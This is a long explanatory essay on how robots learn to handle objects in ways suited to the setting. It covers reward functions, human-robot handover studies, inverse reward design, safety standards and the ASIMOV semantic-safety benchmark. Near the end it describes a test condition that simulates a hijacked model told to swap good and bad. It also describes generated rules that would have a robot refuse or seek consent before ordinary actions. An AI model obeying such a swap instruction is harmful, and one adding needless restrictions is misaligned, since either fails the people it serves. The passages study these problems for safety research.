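# How robots learn the right way to handle objects in different settings, and why they need input from people on the spot

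## What does it mean for a robot to handle an object well, and why does the answer change with the place?

The field of robot manipulation studies how machines grasp, move and use physical objects. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, define manipulation as a robot's ability to perceive its surroundings, plan a task, generate suitable actions and control its hand or gripper to change something in the world. The usual test of success is whether the object arrived where it should and the arm hit nothing on the way. That test works fairly well on a fenced-off assembly line, but it is too weak for kitchens, shops and hospital wards, where several motions usually pass it and people like some of them much better than others. A person's ranking of those motions is a handling preference. Robots can learn some of these preferences from their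 designers and training data, but they have to learn the rest from people at the place where they work.

### A cup, a laptop, a stove and a person

A robot arm at a kitchen counter has to carry a cup from the sink at the left end to a tray at the right end. An open laptop lies between them, with a stove behind it and a person leaning on the front edge of the counter. The arm can go straight over the laptop, back over the burners, or around the front past the person. Each route stays a hand's breadth clear of everything, so a collision checker accepts all three.

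If the cup is full of cold water, the stove is off and the person is an adult, most people would probably send the cup over the stove, where a spill does no damage. If the cup is empty, the short route over the laptop is fine. If the cup is full and a burner is lit, the route past the adult is the best of the three. But if the cup holds hot tea and the person at the counter is a child, that route is the worst.

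Robotics has a standard vocabulary for this. A trajectory is the timed path of the arm and of the object it carries, so a slow and a fast pass over the laptop are two different trajectories. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory or of a state, such as the smallest distance between cup and laptop. A reward function turns the features into a single score, usually by giving each one a weight and adding up (some papers call it a score function or, with the sign reversed, a cost function). Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, who taught robots household and grocery-checkout tasks, write it as

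s(x, y; w) = w · φ(x, y)

where x is the context, y the trajectory, φ the list of feature values and w the list of weights. Context means everything about a situation that can change which way of handling is best. Jain and colleagues assume that the user has a true scoring function of their own, which nobody can observe and on which the user may be unable to put numbers. The robot only ever gets evidence that the person likes one trajectory better than another, and it has to find weights that fit.

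A calculation with invented weights shows how one formula can produce all the reversals in the kitchen. Suppose each metre of travel adds 1 penalty point to a route, carrying liquid above electronics adds 5, passing over a lit burner adds 3, coming within reach of an adult adds 0.5, and bringing hot liquid within reach of a child adds 6. The route over the laptop is 0.8 metres long, the route over the stove is 1.2 metres, and the route round the front is 1.1 metres.

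| Situation | Over the laptop | Over the stove | Past the person | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water, stove off, adult | −5.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 | stove |
| Empty cup, stove off, adult | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 | laptop |
| Cold water, stove lit, adult | −5.8 | −4.2 | −1.6 | person |
| Hot tea, stove lit, child | −5.8 | −4.2 | −7.1 | stove |

The weights are the same in every row, but the feature values change with the situation. The last row also shows a weakness of the method. The top-scoring option still moves hot tea over a lit burner, because a reward function can only rank the options it is given. A sensible cook would leave the tea where it is until the child has moved, but the robot can choose to wait only if waiting is one of those options.

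Fixed weights can work if the features describe combinations, such as "liquid above electronics" rather than just "above the laptop". Jain and colleagues describe each object by yes-or-no properties, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic, so a laptop counts as fragile and electronic and a glass table as fragile only. They give each pairing of a carried object's property with a nearby object's property its own weights, which apply to the distances between the two objects and to whether one is directly below the other. Six properties give 36 pairings. The scheme still can't represent distinctions that nobody listed, such as whether something nearby is a child.

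Many newer robots never compute an explicit formula of this kind. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. When told to put the cup on the tray, it produces one of the three routes. It ranks the routes in the sense that it takes some more readily than others. But that ranking is contained in the network's weights, which come largely from the demonstrations in its training data, so nobody can look up how strongly the model avoids wetting a laptop.

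The phrase "in context" causes some confusion because two groups of researchers use it differently. In-context learning is when a large model adapts to examples or instructions in its prompt without any change to its weights. In-context human input is guidance that people give where and while the robot works, as opposed to rules or data supplied before deployment, that is, before the robot began work at a particular site for particular people. Both occur if a cook says "not over the laptop" and the software copies that sentence into the model's prompt. Each can also occur without the other. In-context learning occurs alone if a manufacturer fills the prompt with examples at the factory, with no user present. In-context human input occurs alone if a cook pushes the arm aside and the robot then adjusts the weights of an ordinary reward function, without a language model.

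### What the ranking depends on

A kitchen knife shows more clearly than a cup that good handling depends on the situation. Handling a knife well means something different at a shop checkout, in a home kitchen and when passing it to someone.

How a robot should handle an object depends first on the object's state. A bare knife has to be carried more carefully than one still in its blister pack. People adjust to such differences without thinking. In *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (Morissette, Baghi and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people passed a paper cup across a table, sometimes empty and sometimes full to the brim with water. With the full cup, the whole handover took longer, as did the phase in which both people held the cup. When one participant wore a touch sensor between the fingers, the signal around the moment of release was also narrower and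 more sudden for the full cup, which the researchers interpreted as a more careful transfer. They call the work preliminary and report no significance tests, so the results support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size.

How a robot should move an object depends on what the nearby objects are, as well as where they are. A robot can carry a knife close to a chopping board but should keep it away from a vase of flowers. It should carry a heavy box around a carton of eggs rather than over it, even when the direct path is clear.

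Good handling also depends on who is nearby. At a checkout, customers stand within reach of the belt, and Jain and colleagues hold that a robot there should strictly keep a knife at a safe distance from them. On a closed lane with nobody around, moving the knife through the same space bothers no one. What people are doing also matters. In *Placing Objects on Table Is Preferred over Direct Handovers*, 25 students aged 18 to 24 received objects from a robot, with a typing game used to simulate being busy. Busy users preferred the robot to put the object on the table rather than hold it out to them, which makes sense, since they could then pick it up when they were ready. *The influence of robot descriptions and distraction on proxemics* (2025) likewise reports that people felt the most discomfort around a robot when they faced simultaneous distractions and the least when they faced none.

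A handling rule can reverse between stages of a task. While the robot carries the knife across the room, more distance from people is better. To hand the knife over, the robot has to bring it close, and then it matters which end reaches the person first. *Intent-Handover* (2025) bases a user study on the hypothesis that people trust a robot more when its grip lets them take an object ready for use, which for a knife means leaving the handle free. Jain and colleagues split each trajectory into three parts and compute features separately for each, because setting an object down may bring it nearer to obstacles and require more care than carrying it. The best way to hand something over can also depend on the object. In *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), where 15 people took objects from a robot that either kept driving or stopped first, one participant would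 have wanted it to stop for a plate of food, "since its safer".

The place adds its own requirements to those set by the knife, the people and the motion. At home, a knife can lie on the counter all afternoon. A shop may want it wrapped before it crosses the checkout belt, and a school canteen may want it back in a locked drawer within a minute.

Finally, two users of the same kitchen can want different things. One cook wants a knife's handle pressed into the palm, while another wants the knife laid on the board and the robot's arm out of the way. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) describes distinct patterns in how people pull an object out of a gripper, and recommends that the robot adapt its release to the current user rather than always let go at the same pulling force. Some people also changed how they pulled over repeated handovers, so a robot might have to adapt to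 the same user more than once.

### Facts, wishes and rules

Good handling can differ between two places because of the physical facts, what people want, or the site's rules. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

The physical facts differ when the cup is full in one kitchen and empty in the other, or when a burner is lit. In the formula, x changes and the feature values change with it, but the weights can stay the same. The robot needs better perception. A person can help by pointing out that the cup is full, but so can a force sensor in the wrist or a thermal camera. Watching people may help too. *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (2021) recorded people carrying glasses that differed in weight and in how much care they needed, and trained classifiers to tell from the movement alone whether the glass required care.

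Two cooks can look at the same full cup, the same cold stove and the same three routes and choose differently because they want different things. The weights w change from one cook to the other, but no camera can detect this because the scene is the same. The robot has to ask, or learn from how the person reacts to a motion they dislike.

A site's rules eliminate trajectories rather than lowering their scores. If a hygiene plan bans raw meat above the salad counter, the robot must reject any trajectory that carries it there, however high the score. The robot therefore needs the site's rules in a form it can use. Asking whoever is nearby is a poor substitute, since a cook in a hurry may allow what the hygiene plan forbids.

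In practice the three are hard to tell apart. Suppose the cook pushes the arm away from the stove. A burner may be hot without the robot having noticed, she may dislike having a machine above her pans, or the building's insurer may not allow the arm there. The push alone doesn't show which reason is right, and a wrong guess causes problems later. If the robot mistakes the hot burner for a preference, it will avoid the stove even when it is cold. If it mistakes her preference for a physical hazard, it will impose that preference on every other cook. If it mistakes the insurer's rule for her preference, the next user can override the rule. So the robot benefits a good deal from learning the reason for a correction as well as the correction itself.

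The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. An older person who wants the robot's arm to move more slowly may be expressing a taste, or may need more time to get out of the way, which is a fact about reaction speed. How much a feature matters to a person can also change with the situation, and then a fixed list of weights no longer describes what that person wants.

### How much people and settings differ in experiments

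Researchers in human-robot interaction have measured some of this variation, mostly for distance, speed and ways of passing things. The most careful recent measurement of distance is in *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026). In the study, 41 people aged 18 to 44, with an average age of 25, each sat in a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked straight at them at 0.4 metres per second. They pressed a mouse button when the robot reached the closest distance they still found comfortable. Each person did this with the robot's arms in four positions, from hanging down to stretched 45 centimetres forward, in each of two rooms, 2.5 and 5 metres wide.

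People stopped the robot farther away when its arms were fully extended than when they were down, by 36 centimetres in the narrow room and 31 centimetres in the wide one. Gao and colleagues measured from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair, and they warn that the shift mixes the length of the arm with any psychological response. The extended arms reached 45 centimetres farther forward, so the nearest part of the robot actually ended up about 9 to 14 centimetres closer to people. Geometry alone could therefore account for the whole effect, without any wish for more space around a robot that looks as if it might grab. In the terms of the kitchen scene, that makes the effect mainly a physical fact, which a robot can compute from its own posture without asking anybody.

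The room's width, by contrast, had no detectable influence on where people stopped the robot (p = 0.114). Yet they rated the narrow room as slightly less comfortable, and 36 of the 41 said afterwards that they had felt more constrained by the robot there. A robot that learned only from the stop button would not have detected this difference between the rooms.

Stopping distances also varied widely between people. With the arms down, the average was between 62 and 66 centimetres, but it took 88 centimetres to satisfy 80 per cent of stops. With the arms extended, it took 1.47 metres. A robot that keeps the same distance from everybody will therefore crowd some people or stay uselessly far from others. The robot in this experiment carried nothing, so applying these results to a robot holding a knife would be a guess.

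Hostettler (2024), in *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements*, tested whether a robot could rely on who a person is instead of asking what they prefer. The study had the largest sample in this group. In February 2024, 930 people watched pairs of videos of an industrial arm and chose the movement they preferred. The groups agreed on most points. Majorities preferred smooth movements to nervous ones, a large range of movement to a small one, and an approach from the side to one straight at them. These majorities held among men and women, young and old, and people in Europe, Africa and North America.

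Speed was the exception, with participants split almost evenly between slow and fast. Location had no effect on this preference, but gender and age did. Men preferred the fast arm more often than women did (57 against 43 per cent), and people up to 30 more often than those over 30 (54 against 44 per cent). In the statistical model, the odds of preferring it were 1.75 times as high for men as for women and 1.49 times as high for the younger group as for the older. These differences are real but of little use for predicting what any one person wants. The model included gender, age, location, education, technology affinity and experience with robots, and it correctly predicted a person's speed preference 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with about half for a coin toss. Asking the person would easily be more accurate. However, participants only watched videos, and someone standing next to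 a moving arm may feel more strongly about its speed.

People's guesses about what others need seem to be no better a guide than those others' demographics. For *Designing for Difference*, Livanec, Londoño and colleagues (2025) filmed a person in a full-body suit playing a robot that unpacked a shopping basket with a human partner. The partner was a young woman, a young man, a man on crutches or an older woman. In some videos the robot put the items for the fridge on the table, and in others it handed them directly to the partner. The order and pace of the items also varied. The team, which included psychologists, roboticists and a cultural anthropologist, wrote down in advance which combinations they expected viewers to find acceptable. For instance, they expected that delivering all the fridge items at once would look bad with an older or disabled partner, because the items would pile up.

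The 112 raters in the United States mostly disagreed. When the robot put the items on the table for the older woman or the man on crutches, the raters scored the rapid delivery and the slower alternating one with no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the crutches were irrelevant to a task people do with their hands, and that some of the differences in pace were too slight for viewers to notice. Raters clearly objected only to a robot that unpacked everything else first and left its partner waiting. Differences between the robot's behaviours explained about a fifth of the variation in ratings (ω² = 0.196). In the planned comparison, raters weakly favoured handovers over placing items on the table, a difference that explained under 2 per cent of the variation (ω² = 0.017).

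The students at the typing game wanted things put on the table instead of handed to them. Both results can be true. The preferences may differ because the students had their hands full, while Livanec and colleagues showed a partner who was free and working on the same job as the robot. They may also differ because the students were taking part rather than watching, and neither experiment can separate the two explanations.

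There is little evidence on how age and culture affect the way a robot should handle objects. In *Assistive Robots for Home Healthcare* (2025), a real robot brought older adults a bottle of water in a simulated home, but there were only eleven participants, aged 62 to 77. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) compares 176 people in Germany with 169 in Japan, but it covers whether they accept a cleaning robot's presence in public, not how a robot should carry or pass things. *SensHRPS* (2025) notes that studies of comfortable distance use such different robots and settings that it is hard to apply one study's figures to another. None of the studies by Gao, Hostettler, Livanec and their colleagues compared dangerous objects with harmless ones, or sites with different rules. These experiments don't show how far a robot should keep a bare knife from a seventy-year-old customer,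 or whether she would want the same distance in her own kitchen.

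## Why can designers not write the preferences down before the robot is deployed?

Jain and colleagues think designers can't write all the handling preferences down at the factory, though that would be the simplest alternative to asking people on site. They argue that these preferences tend to be "hard to describe and anticipate" for a designer who doesn't know where the robot will work and what it will do there, so it is infeasible to code them by hand into a path planner, the software that computes the arm's route.

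A designer who tries to write the preferences down in advance can fail in three ways. They may overlook something that matters, such as a child at the counter. They may think of the laptop on the counter but not know what numerical weight to give the risk of wetting it compared with taking a longer route. And even if they list everything and find good weights for the average buyer, they still don't know what a particular buyer wants. More work before deployment helps with overlooked features, because a careful designer can always list more of them. It helps less with the weights, and it doesn't help the designer learn the preferences of someone who hasn't bought the robot yet.

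The experiments by Jain and colleagues support their claim better for the numbers and the users than for the overlooked features. For comparison with their learning robot, they coded some preferences into a planner by hand. They could tell it to keep a glass of water upright, but they found it difficult to specify that heavy objects shouldn't pass over fragile ones, and the hand-coded planner ranked trajectories worse than the learned one did. They had clearly foreseen this problem, since they could state it in a sentence. The hard part was presumably turning the sentence into numbers that a planner can use. Their learning robot also relied on a list of object properties that they had written beforehand, so people's feedback set the weights of features the designers had already chosen.

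### Keep knives one metre from people

Take a rule that most designers would be happy to sign: keep knives one metre from people. The distances below are invented but ordinary.

At a checkout, the customer stands half a metre from the belt, so every route along it breaks the rule about keeping knives away from people. A planner that treats the rule as absolute finds no route, and the knife stays on the belt within everyone's reach. In a kitchen with 1.2 metres between the counter and the wall, a robot bringing a knife to the chopping board can't get past the cook, so it stops and holds the blade in mid-air until she moves. A robot following the rule also can't hand anyone a knife.

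The designer can add exceptions to the rule, but these also allow things they shouldn't. "Unless the knife is in its packaging" works for most knives at the checkout, but it also covers one in a torn blister pack. "Unless the room is too narrow" lets the robot carry a knife past the cook, but also past her toddler. "Unless the person is reaching for the knife" permits handovers, but somebody reaching for the salt beside it makes much the same movement, and a child may really be reaching for the knife. The designer could limit the exceptions to intact packs and adults. But the designer has to define each added word, such as "intact", "narrow" or "reaching", for rooms they have never seen, and the robot has to recognise what it describes through a camera. Even with these exceptions, the rule doesn't cover a skewer or a broken glass, and it lets the robot swing a knife at full speed 1.01 metres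 from someone's face.

The designer could replace the absolute limit with a penalty for closeness. Suppose a route loses one point for every second it takes and k points for every metre by which the knife comes inside the one-metre zone, where k is a number the designer has to choose.

| Place | Direct route | Detour | The detour wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 2 seconds, 0.5 m from the customer | 8 seconds, 0.7 m away | k is above 30 |
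| Kitchen | 2 seconds, 0.4 m from the cook | 12 seconds, 0.9 m away | k is above 20 |

The shop manager wants the detour because the customers are strangers who haven't agreed to have a robot carry a knife near them. The cook has dinner on the stove and wants the direct route. The shop needs a k above 30 and the kitchen needs one below 20, so no single value suits both. Separate weights for customers and cooks would solve this, but only a designer who foresaw the distinction would include them. Even with separate weights, another cook might want the detour.

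Even the metre is a guess, since the stopping distances that Gao and colleagues measured fell on both sides of it.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

If designers can't write a complete reward function, the robot can still avoid taking an incomplete one literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer meant. That evidence is reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind.

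In one example, a mobile robot has to reach a target across open ground. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for getting to the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then works somewhere with lava. She never thought about lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward exactly drives straight into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward she wrote the proxy. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces, judged by her true reward, in the training environment, meaning the environment she had in mind. Bayes' rule turns this assumption around and gives the probability of each possible true reward:

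P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, w̃ is the weights she wrote, and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ lists the feature totals, such as the number of steps on grass, that a robot following w̃ can expect to collect in M̃. P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it sees her reward, and β is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, each with its own feature totals. This term is needed because the robot learns little from her choice if every alternative would have scored just as well under w.

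The training environment has no lava, so the total for lava is zero whichever reward the designer writes. In the formula, the lava weight in w is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z̃, so it doesn't affect the result. Her reward gives the robot evidence about dirt and grass, but none about whether lava is good or bad. Similarly, a designer who tried out the knife rule in a laboratory full of adult engineers would give the robot no evidence about children.

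A robot that is uncertain about how bad lava is may still drive through it. Suppose it considers lava weights of −5, 0 and +5 equally likely, and a shortcut across two cells of lava gains one point by reducing travel. The lava's average effect on the score is zero, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot prepare for the worst. It draws a set of weights from the posterior (the probabilities the formula gives) and picks the trajectory whose lowest score under any of them is highest. In the example, the shortcut at worst loses ten points for lava and gains one for reduced travel, a net loss of nine, so the robot goes round.

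They tested this in grid worlds where the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. Robots that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case drove into lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per cell that varied with the terrain. The method still worked when the designer's reward used those measurements directly. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target cells, because it was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

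The planner was more reliable when it assumed the worst separately at each time step than when it did so once for a whole trajectory, probably because a small sample of reward weights rarely includes a set that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain. The planner also needs a reference point, because rewards are relative. If the starting position is given a reward of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Staying still is sensible at the edge of a lava field, but less sensible for an arm holding a pan of boiling water above the counter.

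No human designer took part in these experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the proxies at random or wrote them themselves, and their model treats a designer's errors as random. Real designers may well make systematic mistakes, such as repeatedly forgetting children because they test among adults. The researchers also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things too, such as a giant pot of gold. This problem is worse in a kitchen than on open ground, because much of what a household robot meets was never in the factory. A robot that avoided trouble by refusing to move anything near an unknown object would be useless there.

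Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would have to ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea by having the robot choose what to ask. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined it with cautious planning, in which the robot prefers actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. The designer can then supply preferences she forgot to include, but she can't answer questions about things she never knew, such as whether a particular cook minds a knife passing behind her back.

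### What an unbroken vase shows

A robot that arrives at a site can learn something about the people there before anyone gives it an instruction. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people have already been acting at the site, so its present state partly reflects what they want. In the paper's main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room herself and would probably have knocked the vase over if she didn't care about it, so finding it intact is evidence that she does. The carpet isn't evidence either way, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

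The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference precise. For any candidate weights θ, the robot computes how probable the present state s₀ is by adding up all the pasts that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past trajectory ending in s₀ | θ)

The robot assumes that Alice usually chose actions that scored well under the weights θ, and chose almost at random when her options scored about the same. It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable, with a mild prior preference for moderate weights. Finally, it adds a multiple of the weights in its instructions to this θ, so that it still heads for the door.

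Shah and colleagues tried this in five small grid-world tasks and compared it with two methods that penalise the robot for changing things. The difference is clearest in the batteries task, where there were once two batteries and a toy train, and now there is one battery and the train is running. The robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and doesn't mind using up batteries for it, so it delivers the last battery even when its instructions mention only the door. Under both of the other methods, taking a battery counts as damage, so the robot lets the train stop. A kitchen robot also needs to distinguish acceptable use from damage, because cooking uses up ingredients.

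The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it, and the robot broke it. Both methods that penalise change spared it. The robot also spared the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started and considered every possible starting point, because her shortest route from some of those points would have gone through the vase. The state of a room is therefore evidence only about damage that people had a chance to do, so a spotless glass shelf in a kitchen where nobody cooks is weak evidence of how its owner wants glass handled.

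The vase robot's designers also had to give it a complete model of how the room works and a feature that counts broken vases. Without that feature, the robot could not have represented what Alice was avoiding. The method can therefore supply a weight that the designer left out, and perhaps one specific to this household, but not a feature that the designer overlooked.

A room also reveals little about how to handle objects, because it mostly shows where they ended up. Knives on a magnetic strip well above a child's reach suggest where the household wants its knives, but not how fast somebody carried them there or which way the blade pointed. In a shared kitchen, the arrangement also mixes the wishes of several people, and some of it is just mess. Shah and colleagues noticed that preferences inferred from a room tend to favour leaving it as it is, while an instruction usually requires some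 change. They added the two together, but they suggest that the robot might do better to tell the user about the conflict and ask what to do.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of the hand-made parts. Its system learns its own features, as well as models that work backwards from a state to the action that probably led to it. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the system reproduced a skill from a single state in an expert's performance. A snapshot taken during a movement contains much more information about that movement than a tidy counter does about how it was tidied, so this result doesn't show that a robot could learn how to carry a knife by looking at a knife rack.

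### Limits that hold in every kitchen

There is also a good case against Jain and colleagues, because designers can set some safety limits before deployment without local knowledge. A blow that breaks a finger in one kitchen will break it in the next, so a designer can limit how hard an arm can hit in any kitchen. Designers can also calculate some safe distances. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to notice and stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm moves another 0.1 metres while braking, the robot has to react when the person is at least 0.9 metres away. That is close to the one metre in the knife rule, but it is based on speeds and braking times rather than anyone's preferences.

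Safety standards for robots set limits of this kind. The main one for industrial robots, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in February 2025. Its first part, for manufacturers, sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed and sets safety requirements for each class, according to IDEC, which sells industrial control equipment. The second part is for the integrators who build a robot into a working installation. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the new edition also absorbs ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. These robots typically stay safe by limiting the force of any contact or by keeping enough distance to stop in time.

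ISO 10218 also supports much of what Jain and colleagues claim. The scope of its first part, quoted in Genorma's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), describes the robot as an "incomplete machine". Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the second part now explicitly covers the parts a robot handles and its intended use, which the 2011 edition only implied. The ISO working group advises against the word "cobot", according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, because an application can be collaborative but a robot can't. The same arm may be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife, so someone who knows what it will hold and who will be standing next to it has to assess the risk.

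The standard is for industrial environments, so it doesn't cover home kitchens. The one for homes, ISO 13482, dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, including what ISO (2014) calls the mobile servant robot. It was still in force in June 2026, when iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482* listed its revision as an unpublished final draft. The revision extends the standard to service robots in personal and commercial use, and derives its requirements from the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. Those conditions matter if the arm bumps into the cook, but they don't determine whether the robot should carry her tea over the laptop or around it.

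In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive, which these standards support, on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers who follow the new ISO 10218 are already legally presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers, but so far only under the directive. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says this presumption took effect on 7 September 2026, four months before the directive lapses.

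The new regulation affects robots that learn from their users. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains that a machine whose behaviour changes through machine learning must stay within defined limits. A cook could therefore teach her robot to pass closer with a knife, but not closer than the manufacturer's limit. If machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must certify the machine.

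More detailed requirements for AI in machines will come later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk rules apply directly. It requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that no equivalent AI-specific duties apply to AI safety components in machines until then. Manufacturers can meanwhile follow the standards made for the AI Act, but the article argues that a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

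The same regulation also distinguishes safety from convenience, a distinction that learned handling preferences will tend to blur. Software has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it serves only convenience or user assistance. A robot might learn to lay the knife on the board because the cook likes it there, which is a convenience, and to keep it away from her toddler, which is a matter of safety. She may have taught both lessons with the same kind of push, and both may be stored in the same set of weights.

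Within all these limits, the robot can still choose from many trajectories. The Machinery Regulation aims to protect people and also, "where appropriate, domestic animals and property", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. That gives the designer a reason to include the laptop among the features. But it doesn't specify how many seconds the robot should add to its route to avoid the laptop, or whether the laptop's owner would rather get her tea sooner, while it is still hot.

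## Can a robot work out safe handling from the scene and written rules alone?

A robot that runs on a large language model may not need a designer to list the laptop among its features. The model learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people who take for granted that water ruins electronics. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and answers in words, can apply that knowledge to camera images. So a robot might handle things sensibly in a kitchen that nobody has described to it, without asking anyone there. This is the best argument against relying on people on the spot, because it addresses the worry that a designer will overlook something.

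Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give everyday examples of what a robot has to get right. A soft toy shouldn't go on a hot stove, a wine glass should be carried upright, a knife shouldn't point at anyone, and a guest with a nut allergy shouldn't be given peanuts. Roboticists call these limits semantic constraints because they depend on what objects are, not only on their shape. A large model can probably supply all four, but the robot can't apply the peanut rule until it learns which guest has the allergy.

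### Rules from altered photographs

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure this kind of common sense, and a method for supporting it with written rules. They couldn't safely stage thousands of dangerous scenes around real robots, so they made the scenes from harmless pictures.

The process starts with a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks in a home or office. A VLM (Gemini 1.5 Pro) proposes a change that would make the scene riskier, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator makes the change. In a single step, the VLM then generates several contexts for the new picture, a set of instructions for each context with good, neutral or bad consequences, and rules that would prevent the bad consequences. One rule generated from the chainsaw picture was that the robot should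 never point a running chainsaw at any living being.

The benchmark states the robot's context in a line of text because the picture alone doesn't settle what the robot should do. Picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg is reasonable for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but terrible for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Somebody has to give a real robot this information too, though its installer could do so only once.

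The generated rules are numerous and repetitive, and many are too narrow. A program goes through them one by one and adds a rule to the final list only if the list doesn't already cover it and the rule causes no ethical conflict. A language model then amends each rule by repeatedly inventing a situation in which obeying it would go wrong and rewriting the rule to deal with that situation. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which taken literally would stop a surgical robot from performing a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

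The finished list is the robot's constitution. The VLM receives it in a prompt with the image, the context and the instruction, and outputs whether the instruction breaks any rule. The output can also include the reason, the rule broken and a safer alternative. The model's weights don't change, so people can edit the constitution like any other document.

ASIMOV also contains ethical dilemmas and questions based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. The validation set has 310 contexts or images and 2,273 instructions. People supplied 1,140 labels marking instructions as undesirable or not, enough for about half of the instructions. A model's score is the share of its verdicts that match those labels, so random guessing scores about 50 per cent.

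### How much the rules add

The best constitution reached 84.3 per cent agreement with people. Amending a shorter one five times raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Both results are averages over a normal condition and one in which the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad while still obeying the constitution. The second condition simulates a robot whose main model has been hijacked.

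| Rules in the prompt | Working normally | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The normal column is the relevant one for a household robot that nobody has tampered with. There the best constitution scores only about four points higher than no rules, and the 32 rules lowered the score until the language model amended them. Even the four points may overstate how much rules help. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so some of the best one's lead could be luck. They also note that the model without rules had a harder task, because it had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule.

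The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal conditions, barely a point less than the best constitution, which runs to about 298,000 characters. Most of the knowledge evidently comes from the model, and the rules mainly prompt it to use it. This supports the case against asking people. Long, specific rules were much more useful when the model was instructed to confuse good with bad, since a ban on leaving a fenced area doesn't depend on anyone's idea of harm. Sermanet and colleagues also defend written rules on the grounds that people can inspect them and that the smaller models on board a robot may lack the knowledge to do without them.

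The researchers acknowledge that a model can often judge an instruction in the automatically generated part of the benchmark without using the picture. For example, swinging a chainsaw around is a bad idea in any room. To correct for this, they collected by hand a small set of 59 images and 159 instructions, such as "Place finger under this", where the answer depends entirely on the picture. But none of the 1,140 human labels belong to that set, so the agreement rates are better evidence about reading instructions than about interpreting scenes.

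Their other reservation is that no single constitution suits every setting, and they don't recommend one. The generator once produced a rule that the robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule would make a robot useless in most buildings, but they point out that a healthcare facility might want it. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital needs robots that work close to people. They want people to review and edit the rules for each environment.

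Written rules would work well for a site's requirements, such as a ban on raw meat above the salad counter. A manager can write these down before deployment, so the cooks don't have to explain them. Written rules work less well for how to move. One generated constitution requires the robot to move slowly and predictably near humans and to pass objects safely and respectfully, but a designer would still have to decide how slowly. Several generated rules also require the robot to consult people. It must seek clarification when instructions are unclear, ask a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, and obtain consent before performing any action, which, taken literally, would mean asking before it picks up each object.

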